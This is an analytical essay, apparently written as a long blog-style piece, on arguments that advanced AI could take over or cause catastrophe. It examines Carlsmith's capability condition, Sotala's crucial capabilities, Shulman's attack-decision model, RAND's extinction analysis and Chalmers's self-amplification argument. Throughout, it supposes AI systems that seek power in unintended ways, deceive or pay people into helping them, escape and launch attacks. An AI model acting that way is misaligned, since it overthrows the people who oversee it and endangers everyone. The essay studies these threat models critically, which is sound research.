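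Carlsmith calls the comparison suggestive, "but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species is also limited, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for that control. Carlsmith notes that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The most powerful human actors have been groups with technology. In a 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he adds that no single human took over from the chimpanzees, although humans as a whole now dominate them.

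Carlsmith gives more weight to another difference, which is that people control much of the process that produces AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He leaves open whether that control will be good enough. Despite these doubts, his *Shorter version of report on existential risk* describes AI development as learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species".

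The comparison also benefits from hindsight. Someone watching early humans and chimpanzees might well have guessed that strength, climbing and finding fruit would decide which species controlled a forest, and chimpanzees would have done well by those measures. People now include language and teaching because they know which species gained control. The chimpanzee case makes it plausible that superiority in a few abilities can be enough, but it provides no method for picking those abilities in advance.

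### Carlsmith's capability condition

Carlsmith's main argument doesn't rely on chimpanzees. It has six premises:

1. By 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties, which he calls advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy.
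4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, of more than a trillion dollars in total.
5. This will go on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. A system has strategic awareness if its model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what it would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

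A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military or political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together, provided that they automate the tasks almost completely. The condition has this logical form:

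There is a set of tasks S such that P(S), and a(t) > h(t) for every task t in S.

Here P(S) means that doing the tasks in S at an advanced level gives significant power, a(t) is the AI system's level at task t, and h(t) is the level of the best humans. Carlsmith requires a(t) > h(t) for every task in at least one set S that satisfies P(S), whereas Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires it for every intellectual task.

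Different systems can therefore meet the condition in different ways. One might outperform everyone at research and engineering, and another at hacking and persuasion, without either dominating the other. S could contain just one task, if that task alone gives enough power.

This is why the condition requires neither AGI nor superintelligence. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains, whereas Carlsmith's system can be hopeless at any task outside S. Carlsmith also lists several meanings of "human-level AI", including a system that can do anything a given human can do, and machines that do roughly any job better and more cheaply than human workers. He would choose the second as a more precise threshold, but doesn't think the danger depends on reaching it.

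Carlsmith writes that in setting the advanced capability condition he errs on the side of "necessary" rather than "sufficient" for risk, and that the condition includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in aggregate. He has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and doubts that one exists. In terms of the danger set, he wants a region that contains the profiles that could take over, even if it also contains others that could not. It is debatable whether the condition is even necessary, since a very large number of merely competent AI systems might gain power without outperforming the best humans at anything.

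Carlsmith's probabilities reflect this caution. In 2021 he put a 65% chance on systems with all three properties being feasible by 2070. Assuming his first four premises held, including the damage in the fourth, he put only a 40% chance on the problem growing until nearly all humans lost power. His six estimates multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his overall figure to above 10%. The claim that being better at tasks that give power is enough for takeover is stronger than Carlsmith's.

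Small differences in how the capability premise is worded can change which systems satisfy it. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, summarizes the premise as AI systems performing "many important tasks at or above human level". An AI system that beat everyone at hacking and persuasion but did everything else badly could meet Carlsmith's condition but not Hadshar's, because two tasks are not many. A system that matched an ordinary worker at bookkeeping, translation and scheduling might satisfy Hadshar's wording and still fail Carlsmith's, because it would not outperform any expert and bookkeeping gives little power.

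### Choosing the abilities

In the invented example from earlier, the AI system scores 9, 7, 8 and 7 on hacking, biology, persuasion and AI research, while humans score 6 on each. It dominates humans on these four abilities. It no longer dominates them if the list also includes long-term planning, where it scores 5 and humans score 8, or physical action, where it scores 2 and humans score 9.

Six abilities can form 63 lists of one or more abilities. The AI system dominates on the 15 lists drawn only from its four strengths, and humans dominate on the three drawn only from planning and physical action. Neither side dominates on the other 45. Anyone who chooses the list after seeing the scores can therefore make either side come out ahead, just as with weights.

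Dominance is easier to reach on a shorter list, but it is harder to show that the list leaves out nothing relevant. The AI system in the earlier example has a 90% chance of leading on each of six abilities. Suppose each ability also has a 20% chance of being one where takeover requires superiority, and all these chances are independent.

| Abilities on the list | Chance that the AI system leads on all of them | Chance that no missing ability matters |
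|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% |
| 2 | 81% | 41% |
| 4 | 66% | 64% |
| 6 | 53% | 100% |

Cutting the list from six abilities to two raises the chance of dominance from 53% to 81%, but it leaves a 59% chance that at least one of the discarded abilities matters. The AI system is the same in every row, so a shorter list only moves the uncertainty from whether the system is ahead to whether being ahead on that list is enough.

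A proponent could avoid the problem by defining the list as whatever abilities turn out to win, but the claim that a system with those abilities could take over would then be true by definition, and nobody could use it to predict a takeover. Carlsmith comes close to this in his talk when he describes systems with advanced capability as "powerful enough to be dangerous if they go wrong". If that were the definition, nobody could use advanced capability as evidence of danger. But he then defines it by performance at tasks such as science and persuasion, which researchers can test without knowing who would win a conflict.

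The list of abilities that give power has to be fixed before anyone looks at the scores. One way to do this is to start from a particular harm and work out which abilities it requires, as engineers do with a fault tree. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, narrows his "domains of interest" to the tasks an intelligence explosion would depend on, because performance on narrower tasks is better specified. A definite list helps sceptics as much as proponents, because it also lets them ask how hard it would be to improve performance on each task.

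Carlsmith's examples of powerful tasks are a start, but phrases such as "tasks like" leave room to add or remove items later. The list can be checked against the eleven factors he discusses in his report that could decide whether an AI system gains power. Several of them, including secrecy, money and coordination between copies, aren't among his example tasks. Anyone who leaves them off the list should explain why they don't matter or how the listed abilities would supply them.

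Such an explanation is fairly easy to give for physical action. Carlsmith points out that an AI system might take over automated factories, laboratories or drones, and that it could pay, persuade or threaten people into working for it. If so, a score of 2 on physical action may not limit it much. How far this works depends on the world at the time, since an AI system can do more with a network of robotic factories than with factories staffed by people who may refuse to cooperate.

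Leaving out planning is harder to justify. Carlsmith gives strategy as an example of a powerful task, though "some set of tasks" allows a set without it. With such a set, the AI system in the example might have advanced capability but lack strategic awareness, which Carlsmith loosely describes as understanding the effects of gaining power about as well as humans do. Its dominance on four abilities also doesn't put it in the danger set from the earlier takeover example.

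A commenter on the blog post raised a related worry that although capable AI systems will probably learn to avoid what they do badly, as people do, a system attempting something really big will have trouble with tasks it is very bad at. The commenter concluded that the risk will look stranger than stories in which AI smoothly solves every problem, not that it will disappear. We can't tell from a list of a system's strengths how much a weak ability will bottleneck them.

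Even a good list goes out of date, as a danger set does. Carlsmith acknowledges that the link between tasks and power can shift dramatically as technology and society change. It is legitimate to revise the list because that link has shifted, but not because an AI system has just pulled ahead at something.

### Choosing the human opponent

So far the example has used one column for "humans", who score 6 on each of the four abilities where the AI system leads. That column doesn't specify which humans the AI system is compared with. The next table replaces it with two experts and a large research institute. The scores are again invented, and the AI system is the same.

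| Ability | Hacker | Biologist | Better of the two | AI system | Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 9 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Biology | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Persuasion | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| AI research | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The AI system dominates the hacker, because it is equally good at hacking and AI research and better at the rest. It also dominates the biologist. But it doesn't dominate the combined profile, which takes the better expert's score at each ability, because it only equals that profile. This can happen only with an exact tie. A system that dominates both experts is at least as good as the better of them at every ability, so one extra point at any ability would make it dominate the combined profile too.

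The gap is much wider if the AI system only beats each expert on average. A system with 7 on all four abilities has a higher average than the hacker, at 6, or the biologist, at 5.25. But the hacker can do the hacking and the biologist the persuading, and on every ability at least one of them matches or beats the system. Showing that an AI system scores higher overall than any one person is therefore far from showing that it could beat two people who divide the work.

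The human envelope extends this to everyone by taking, for each ability, the best level that any human or human institution reaches. If it covered only the two experts and the institute, it would be 10, 9, 8 and 9, which dominates the AI system. The institute alone doesn't dominate it, because the AI system is better at persuasion.

Carlsmith appears to mean individuals when he writes of "the best humans". He warns that outperforming the best individual workers, even by significant margins, doesn't imply outperforming the best human collectives with the best available technology. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes a stronger version of this point as an objection, that AI could become much smarter than any individual human and still be no match for humanity as a whole.

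How much an institution adds depends on the task. Carlsmith notes that organizations outdo individuals especially at work they can split into parallel parts, though the abilities of their members still limit them. A thousand engineers can check far more code than one, but a group that size can't hold a private conversation with a minister much better than its most persuasive member. AI systems can form organizations too. Carlsmith suggests that copies of one system might coordinate and share information much more effectively than human groups, if they can get enough computing power. It would therefore be misleading to compare a human institution with a single copy of an AI system that could run as thousands of copies.

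The human envelope is also a demanding standard, because no real opponent meets it. The best hackers may work for a government that the best biologists don't trust, and both may learn of an attack too late. An AI system could therefore fall short of the envelope and still defeat the people who oppose it. For a particular takeover scenario, the relevant opponents are the institutions that would detect and resist the attempt, with the skills and equipment they have at the time.

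Carlsmith similarly writes that success depends both on a system's absolute capability and on the opposition it faces. He cites Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". An AI system may be far better at hacking than anyone is today, which is a supercapability, but this gives it no superpower if defences have improved just as much by then.

Those defences may include other AI systems. Garfinkel and colleagues also parody the appeal to teamwork. Their mock proofs include the claims that people can join together to become larger than any machine, and that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. The second claim is true, but it doesn't stop the machine from crushing the human. Similarly, a person working with an AI system can do at least as much as the system alone, but only if the system cooperates.

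If the defenders had a trusted AI system with the same abilities as the attacker, the attacker could not dominate them on any list of abilities, because they would be at least as good at each one. So restricted dominance holds against defenders who use AI only if their trusted systems are weaker than the attacker in some way that the defenders cannot make up for by other means.

Carlsmith gives reasons to think this could happen. Making a system safe may cost money or reduce its capability, which he calls an alignment tax, and cautious developers who accept it may fall behind reckless ones. If the tax were one point on every ability, the trusted system would score 8, 6, 7 and 6, and the attacker would dominate it. The defenders would then have to make up the difference with their institutions, their numbers or the resources they already control. Rapid progress would make this harder, because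 a lead of a few months would give a larger advantage. Carlsmith calls the human position "tenuous" if basically all of the most capable systems are seeking power in unintended ways and also drive most scientific, technological and economic growth, though he doesn't consider defeat certain.

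## The reply that one decisive ability is enough

Restricted dominance still requires an AI system to beat the best humans at everything on a list. Kaj Sotala argued in a 2018 book chapter, "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk", that a catastrophe might require less. He summarized the argument in a blog post, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*.

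Sotala starts from the usual argument that an AI system could become superintelligent and that a superintelligent system could take over the world. Superintelligence matters to this argument only because it includes, by assumption, whatever mental abilities a takeover requires. A system with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, though it might be too weak in other areas to count as superintelligent. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and warns that people who watch only for superintelligence could miss a "dumb" AI that has them.

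He names three candidates and doesn't claim the list is complete. Social manipulation means getting people to act in ways that advance the system's goals, and manipulating one head of state may be enough. Cyberwarfare means attacking the computers that run critical infrastructure. Biological warfare means developing and releasing diseases.

Sotala argues that the objection that intelligence has many dimensions fails, because an AI system only has to excel in the dimensions that matter for the harm. He is right, but he leaves open how many dimensions matter. He allows for combinations of abilities as well as single ones, and a combination of five could be nearly as hard to reach as dominance. A stronger claim is that some ability is decisive, meaning that a high enough level of it suffices for the harm whatever the system's other abilities are.

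The level of ability that counts as dangerous depends on the defences, as with any danger set. In Sotala's example, biological warfare, it depends on how well the world can defend itself against an outbreak.

An ability need not be superhuman to be dangerous. Sotala points out that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. He adds that the Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year. In his view, the values of the people in key positions, rather than any lack of ability, have kept anyone from using such weapons to kill on that scale.

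These examples show that a catastrophe doesn't require superhuman ability, but they don't show that one ability is enough. A president can start a nuclear war because other people built the missiles, maintain them and obey the order to launch. An AI system without that authority would have to gain it or bypass it, which could take several abilities. The evidence on hacking is also limited. Sotala notes that no cyberattack on record at the time had directly contributed to a death, including the two he cites. The WannaCry worm of 2017 infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care, and an attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off about half the homes in a region of 1.3 million people.

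### Enough for a catastrophe or enough for domination

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages that would let an AI system achieve complete world domination. Sotala thinks arguments about AI risk don't need such a large advantage. An AI system that destroyed most of humanity and itself would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, but it would still have caused a catastrophe. He therefore defines a "major strategic advantage" as advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and at least ten million deaths.

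Ten million people is about one in 800. To kill that many, an attacker has to get through the defences only once, whatever happens to it afterwards, while to dominate the world it also has to survive retaliation, stop the survivors from regrouping and keep its own power supply running. Some defences could therefore prevent a decisive advantage but not a major one, as Sotala notes. For example, stockpiles and scattered military bases might let a country recover from a pandemic without saving the first ten million victims.

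Biological warfare shows most clearly how one ability could give an AI system a major advantage without giving it a decisive one. Suppose a system scores 10 in biology but 2 in physical action. It might design a disease that would kill a billion people if someone made and released it. But the dead would include the engineers who run the power stations and the workers who make computer chips. Sotala observes that an AI system that still depends on the human economy endangers its own resources by attacking that economy, and that such an attack may require a further ability, such as rebuilding infrastructure.

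An AI system might still attack without a decisive advantage. Sotala borrows a simplified model from Carl Shulman in which a rational system attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

Here P is the system's estimate of its chance of success, and each U is the value it expects from that outcome. Suppose it values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation with humans at 40. It will attack only if P is above 40%. If it expects a rival AI to take over soon, and this lowers the value of cooperation to 5, it will attack if P is above 5%. So a system with one strong ability and a 10% chance of success would attack in the second case but not in the first. The attack would probably fail, but it could still kill millions of people. Sotala describes a scenario of this kind, "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which several systems do catastrophic damage before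 people contain them.

A major advantage might also become a decisive one. Sotala suggests that a system could extort resources by threatening limited damage, or that a first catastrophe could weaken institutions so badly that they fail to stop the next out-of-control AI. Both routes are possible but add steps. Extortion works only if the victims can't retaliate effectively, so the system might have to hide, win allies or control an organization that nobody can attack without enormous collateral damage. The ability to kill ten million people doesn't provide any of these protections. The argument that one decisive ability is enough is therefore much stronger for catastrophe than for takeover.

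### Many paths or many steps

Sotala also uses crucial capabilities to answer a different objection, that AI catastrophe scenarios require too many things to happen in a row. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he replied that there are several paths to disaster, any one of which could be enough, and that people would have to block them all.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines two ways of modelling a disaster. In a conjunctive model, the disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it can't be more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. The article's standard example of a conjunctive model is Carlsmith's argument, in which all six premises must be true, and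 its standard example of a disjunctive model is a 2022 post by Nate Soares. The article adds that both kinds of model simplify, since a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

In a disjunctive model, catastrophe happens if any one of several paths succeeds. Suppose there are three paths, through hacking, persuasion and biology, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, so the chance of catastrophe is 14.3%. If the three paths always succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on whether the system can avoid detection, the chance of catastrophe is only 5%. If at most one path can succeed, it is 15%.

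Most cases will fall between full independence and moving together, though a defence against one path can also make another more likely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting access to the most capable AI models. That could keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists, but it could also concentrate power among the few who still have access.

Independence matters just as much to Soares's argument. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the chance of ruin above 90% because he thinks humanity has to get several things right. The world must offer a way to use AI that prevents disaster, researchers must solve the technical problem of giving AI the right goals, and the organizations that build it must act well under pressure. If each had an independent 50% chance of going right, all three would go right 12.5% of the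 time, and ruin would be 87.5% likely. If they all went right or wrong together, ruin would be 50% likely. Soares accepts that a civilization able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so multiplying the separate chances understates the odds of survival. He remains pessimistic because he thinks civilization is generally incompetent, and cites the US government's response to COVID-19.

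Soares's disjunctive model lists ways people could fail to make AI safe rather than AI abilities, and he says little about what an unsafe system would do next. A commenter called titotal objected that Soares treats the AI's victory as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor at science and mathematics. He noted that people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads in under a second, and thought this gap in mathematical ability might be enough by itself for AI to far outclass humans.

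MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a more general version of this claim. It argues that an AI system capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because any one of several advantages would be enough, such as thinking faster or being better at mathematics. Such a system already has many abilities besides the decisive one. Fast multiplication alone doesn't make a pocket calculator dangerous. Bensinger expects more from AI because a single mind could hold a hundred mathematical structures in view at once and notice connections between them, which requires much more than fast multiplication. One extra advantage may well be enough for a system that is otherwise about as capable as a good engineer, but it doesn't follow that the same advantage would be enough for a system with serious weaknesses.

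How people divide up an argument can also distort the estimate. Carlsmith worries that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the total. Someone who would have given a single premise 95% might split it into three, give each 90%, and end up with 73%. Listing separate paths to catastrophe can inflate the total instead. Fourteen independent paths with a 5% chance each give a 51% chance of catastrophe, and it is easy to list fourteen if nobody checks whether they are independent or whether each deserves 5%.

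Carlsmith gives two reasons to keep his method. Using fewer premises can hide conditions that still have to hold, and some outcomes require many things to be true. He also calls his total a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false. For example, systems that lack one of his three properties might still seek power in unintended ways. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that figure much too low.

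### The steps inside each path

Each path on a list of alternatives may require many steps, all of which must succeed. An attack through hacking, for example, might require the system to get into a network, stay hidden, work out which machines matter and prevent engineers from restoring them. If each step independently has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has a chance of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With three independent paths of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is 17.6%, much lower than someone might guess after seeing three plausible stories with even odds at every step.

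The paths may also share steps, which further lowers the chance that at least one of them succeeds. The next table gives that chance for the three paths when some of the four steps are common to all of them.

| Steps common to all three paths | Chance that at least one path succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% |
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 14.5% |
| 3 | 10.9% |
| 4 | 6.25% |

A step that every path shares hardly matters if it has a 50% chance, but if it has only a 2% chance, the total chance can't be more than 2%, however many paths there are.

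Research at the RAND Corporation provides a real example of shared steps. The physical scientist Michael Vermeer reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that his team examined whether AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or powerful greenhouse gases. The team thought that the last two could conceivably work, but that AI would need the same four things in every case. It would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep going without humans to support it. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the risk of deliberate extinction couldn't exceed 6.25%, however many ways of killing people AI had.

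Vermeer's threshold was extinction, which is much higher than Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths. His team decided that nuclear war fell short of it because some people would survive, although he calls such a war cataclysmic. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. An AI system would have to survive without human support to hunt down the last survivors, but not to cause a pandemic. The RAND analysis is therefore evidence against one ability being enough for extinction, but it gives little reason to doubt that one could be enough for catastrophe.

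Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that killing a population is easy for anyone who already controls it, and that an AI system that had taken control would have billions of years to kill everyone. That is a good answer to Vermeer's doubts about reaching every isolated community. But it assumes the system has already gained control, which is the step one ability is least likely to achieve by itself.

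Sotala's own scheme also requires several conditions to hold together. His summary table lists several sources of AI capability, such as cyberwarfare or a rapid gain in intelligence, and several ways for a system to become free to act, such as escaping or being released for profit. Entries under the same heading are alternatives, but a dangerous system needs at least one entry under each heading. Suppose that a catastrophe requires capability, freedom to act and a reason to attack, and that each can come about in three independent ways, each with a 20% chance. The chance of meeting each requirement is then 49%, and the chance of meeting all three is about 12%. Treating the nine entries as nine complete paths to catastrophe would wrongly give 87%.

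The same mistake is possible with capability profiles. In the six-ability example, the AI system scores 9 on hacking and 5 on planning. It can carry out an attack that requires only a hacking score of at least 8, but not one that also requires a planning score of at least 6, perhaps because the attacker has to keep a power grid down while engineers try to restore it. Both attacks could be called "cyberwarfare", and raising the system's hacking score from 9 to 10 would not make the second one possible.

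Planning is an especially likely hidden requirement. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists the abilities he thought would be important for taking control of the world. Strategizing, which is used to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, is listed separately from abilities such as social manipulation. If Bostrom is right to separate them, a brilliant manipulator could still choose the wrong person to manipulate or act at the wrong time.

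*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to threatening humanity with catastrophe. Without such accounts, nobody can tell whether a path to catastrophe has one requirement or many.

### Showing that an ability is decisive

Someone who claims that an ability is decisive has to specify the harm, the defences and the level of ability required, and then account for every other step between the ability and the harm. Some steps may be unnecessary. The ability may accomplish others, as when a hacker opens a valve through the computer that controls it. People or existing machines may do the rest. One way to check is to lower the system's other abilities one at a time and ask whether the attack would still work. If it fails when planning drops from 5 to 3, hacking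 isn't decisive for that harm.

The condition "whatever the rest of the profile" only has to cover profiles that developers could actually build. A system with hacking at 9 and no ability to plan probably can't exist, since breaking into a well-defended network involves doing many things in the right order. If every system with hacking at 8 also had planning of at least 6, the hacking score would be enough to identify the dangerous systems, even though the attack used both abilities. But the defender would need evidence that AI abilities develop together in this way.

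The claim is easiest to defend for a catastrophe in which people supply the missing abilities. *AI and cheap weapons* suggests that AI's greatest contribution to insecurity between states might be research that finds cheaper and more lethal ways of causing catastrophic damage, and that some narrow abilities could be as dangerous as those that emerge only with general superintelligence. Suppose a terrorist group has a laboratory, money and a way to release a pathogen, but doesn't know how to design one. For that group and that harm, an AI system's ability to design the pathogen would be decisive, even if the system had no long-term planning or physical ability. Anyone defending the claim would still have to show that such groups are likely to exist, that they could follow the design, and that public health measures wouldn't contain the outbreak.

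Takeover is harder because the people who supply the system's missing abilities would be helping to remove themselves from power. Some might help for money or because the system had deceived them, but the system would have to keep or replace their help until humanity could no longer regain control. A system that began with only one strong ability would have to use it to acquire the others.

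## The reply that one ability can produce the others

Skill at building AI systems is the ability most likely to produce the ones a system lacks. A system with this skill could build a successor that is better at planning or controlling robots, and that successor could build another. I. J. Good's argument works this way, but it starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Chalmers (2010), in a section of *The Singularity* titled "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", starts from a single ability.

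In the usual version of the argument, machines more intelligent than people build machines more intelligent still. Chalmers points out that this assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between systems. Intelligence also both lets machines build better machines and makes the outcome important. Chalmers gives these two roles to separate abilities, G and H. G is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with more G. H is any ability we care about, such as doing science, creating weapons or taking over the world. He suggests programming ability as G and some specific reasoning ability as H.

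### How the argument works

Let G(x) be system x's level of G, and G′(x) the highest level of G that x can build into another system. Chalmers defines two ways in which one ability can follow another. G strictly tracks H if, for any two systems a and b where a has more G,

H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

So a system with 10% more G has at least 10% more H. G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, every system with enough G exceeds that level. The argument then has two premises:

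1. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans. Humans can build a system with more G than they have, and G strictly tracks G′ along the chain of systems that follows, in which each has more G than its builder.
2. G loosely tracks H in those systems.

G and H will therefore both rise far above human levels unless something stops systems from using their ability to build other systems. Chalmers uses the term "defeater" for anything that stops them, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build.

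Suppose humans have a G of 100 and can build a system with a G of 110. That system has 10% more G than humans, so by strict tracking it can build a system with at least 10% more G than the best one humans can build, or at least 121. The next can build one with at least 133.1. If the premise holds for every generation, G passes a hundred times the human level after 49 generations. "Humans" here has to mean the whole AI research community with its tools, because that community builds the first system.

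H may take longer to increase than G. In one of Chalmers's examples, a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, which takes 73 generations at 10% each. It could take far longer, because loose tracking sets no limit on how much G must increase to produce a given increase in H. Suppose H equals 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of G, and humans have a level of 1 on both. The second premise is true, since H has no ceiling. But a hundredfold increase in G only triples H, and a hundredfold increase in H takes about 2,400 generations. Someone who uses the argument to predict danger therefore has to show that a given gain in programming ability improves persuasion or strategy, and estimate by how much.

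Most of the difficulty lies in the first premise, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. In his example, it fails when a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares that case with two others.

| Gain in G per generation | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% every time | 100 times the starting level after 49 generations |
| 10% at first, halving whenever G quadruples | 100 times the starting level after about 180 generations |
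| 10% at first, halving every generation | Never more than about 21% above the starting level |

Returns diminish in the last two rows, but growth levels off only in the last one. Diminishing returns are a reason to expect slower growth. To show that G will stay near the human level, a critic also has to show that returns diminish quickly.

Percentage growth also depends on the scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled measure, such as a logarithm. The same is true of G. The sequence 100, 110, 121 grows by 10% each time, but its logarithms, 2, 2.041 and 2.083, grow by a shrinking percentage. So Chalmers no longer has to rank whole minds, but he still needs a meaningful ratio scale for one ability, whereas dominance requires only an order. The choice of scale matters less for a particular harm, because it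 doesn't change how many generations it takes before a system can shut down a given power grid.

### From an uneven profile to a dominant one

If one ability can produce the others, an AI system's present weaknesses may not last. Suppose the AI system from the six-ability example builds a second system, which builds a third, with these invented scores:

| Ability | Humans | First system | Second system | Third system |
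|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Biology | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Persuasion | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| AI research | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Long-term planning | 8 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Physical action | 9 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The first two systems are incomparable with humans, and the third dominates them. But the second system is already in the danger set from the earlier takeover example, which required at least 8 in hacking and persuasion, 7 in planning and 5 in physical action. Someone who tested only the first system would correctly place it outside that set, but could still be wrong to feel safe.

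The numbers for planning and physical action depend on the assumption that Chalmers's second premise is true of those abilities. If better AI research doesn't improve those abilities, the later systems stay incomparable with humans and outside the set.

Chalmers says that G doesn't have to track H itself, only H′, the ability to create systems that have H. In his example, a better designer of AI systems may be no happier, but it may well be better at designing happy systems. Similarly, a system that is bad at persuasion could build another system that is good at it. If the two cooperated, they would have a combination of abilities that neither has alone.

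The process might even start from a system far below humans overall, if it could improve itself. Chalmers accepts this in principle but thinks humans are the clearest case of a system that can start the process.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes a similar argument about three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. They differ in direct reach, Bostrom's term for the problems each can solve by itself. For example, a fast mind is better suited to a long series of steps, and a collective to work that splits into parts. But he thinks they have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

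Systems can have the same indirect reach without being equally dangerous. Bostrom notes that present-day humans also have this reach if they can eventually create any form of superintelligence, but that a superintelligence could create the other forms much faster than humans could create their first. The risk therefore depends on how long a system would take to gain the abilities it lacks, and on whether anyone would stop it in that time.

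Bostrom made a similar claim about six skills, which he called "superpowers" when a system excels at them: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system that excels at intelligence amplification could improve itself until it had the other five superpowers. Other superpowers might also lead to the rest. A brilliant strategist, for instance, could arrange for human researchers to work on improving it. Bostrom was unsure whether a system with some superpowers could go long without being able to get the others. He thought a large enough collective of humanlike minds might have the economic superpower but not the strategic one.

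### What could stop the process

Chalmers groups the obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles would mean that no interesting ability amplifies itself, because humans are near the upper limit, can't take the first step, or would soon meet diminishing returns. With a correlation obstacle, programming ability could increase greatly without improving science, warfare or diplomacy. Manifestation obstacles, such as disasters, shortages of energy or money, lack of interest, and deliberate prevention, would keep systems from using an ability they have.

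He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. Governments could ban the research, though cadets and staff at West Point told him that the US military wouldn't try, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. An AI system might also decide that creating a successor was against its interests. One system that greatly valued creating better ones might be enough to overcome this reluctance, but only if it came first, because other advanced systems could otherwise restrain it.

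Progress by small steps could also get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse. Chalmers replies that designers can spot a promising design some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping".

Chalmers returned to the argument in 2012 in *The Singularity: A Reply*, after 26 commentaries on his article. He was disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it. He also repeated a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, we train a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is part of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

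Chalmers suggests that the parody may fail because we don't know how to train a superteacher, and because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better. The limits of the human brain could make returns diminish quickly. Engineers, by contrast, can redesign an AI system and give it more hardware. This difference may well be large enough to save the argument about AI, but the parody shows that Good's reasoning isn't valid for every skill that includes the ability to produce that skill in others.

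Marcus Hutter, one of the commentators, asked what it would mean for intelligence to explode, and distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. Chalmers agrees that the boundary is hard to draw. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us, even if its algorithms were no better than ours. If everything sped up equally, those inside the process might not notice, though Chalmers expects some things to stay slow enough for comparison.

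The answer affects which abilities would rise with G. If G rises because AI systems run faster and in more copies, abilities that benefit from more working time, such as finding flaws in software, should rise too. Negotiation would improve less, since the person on the other side still replies at human speed.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

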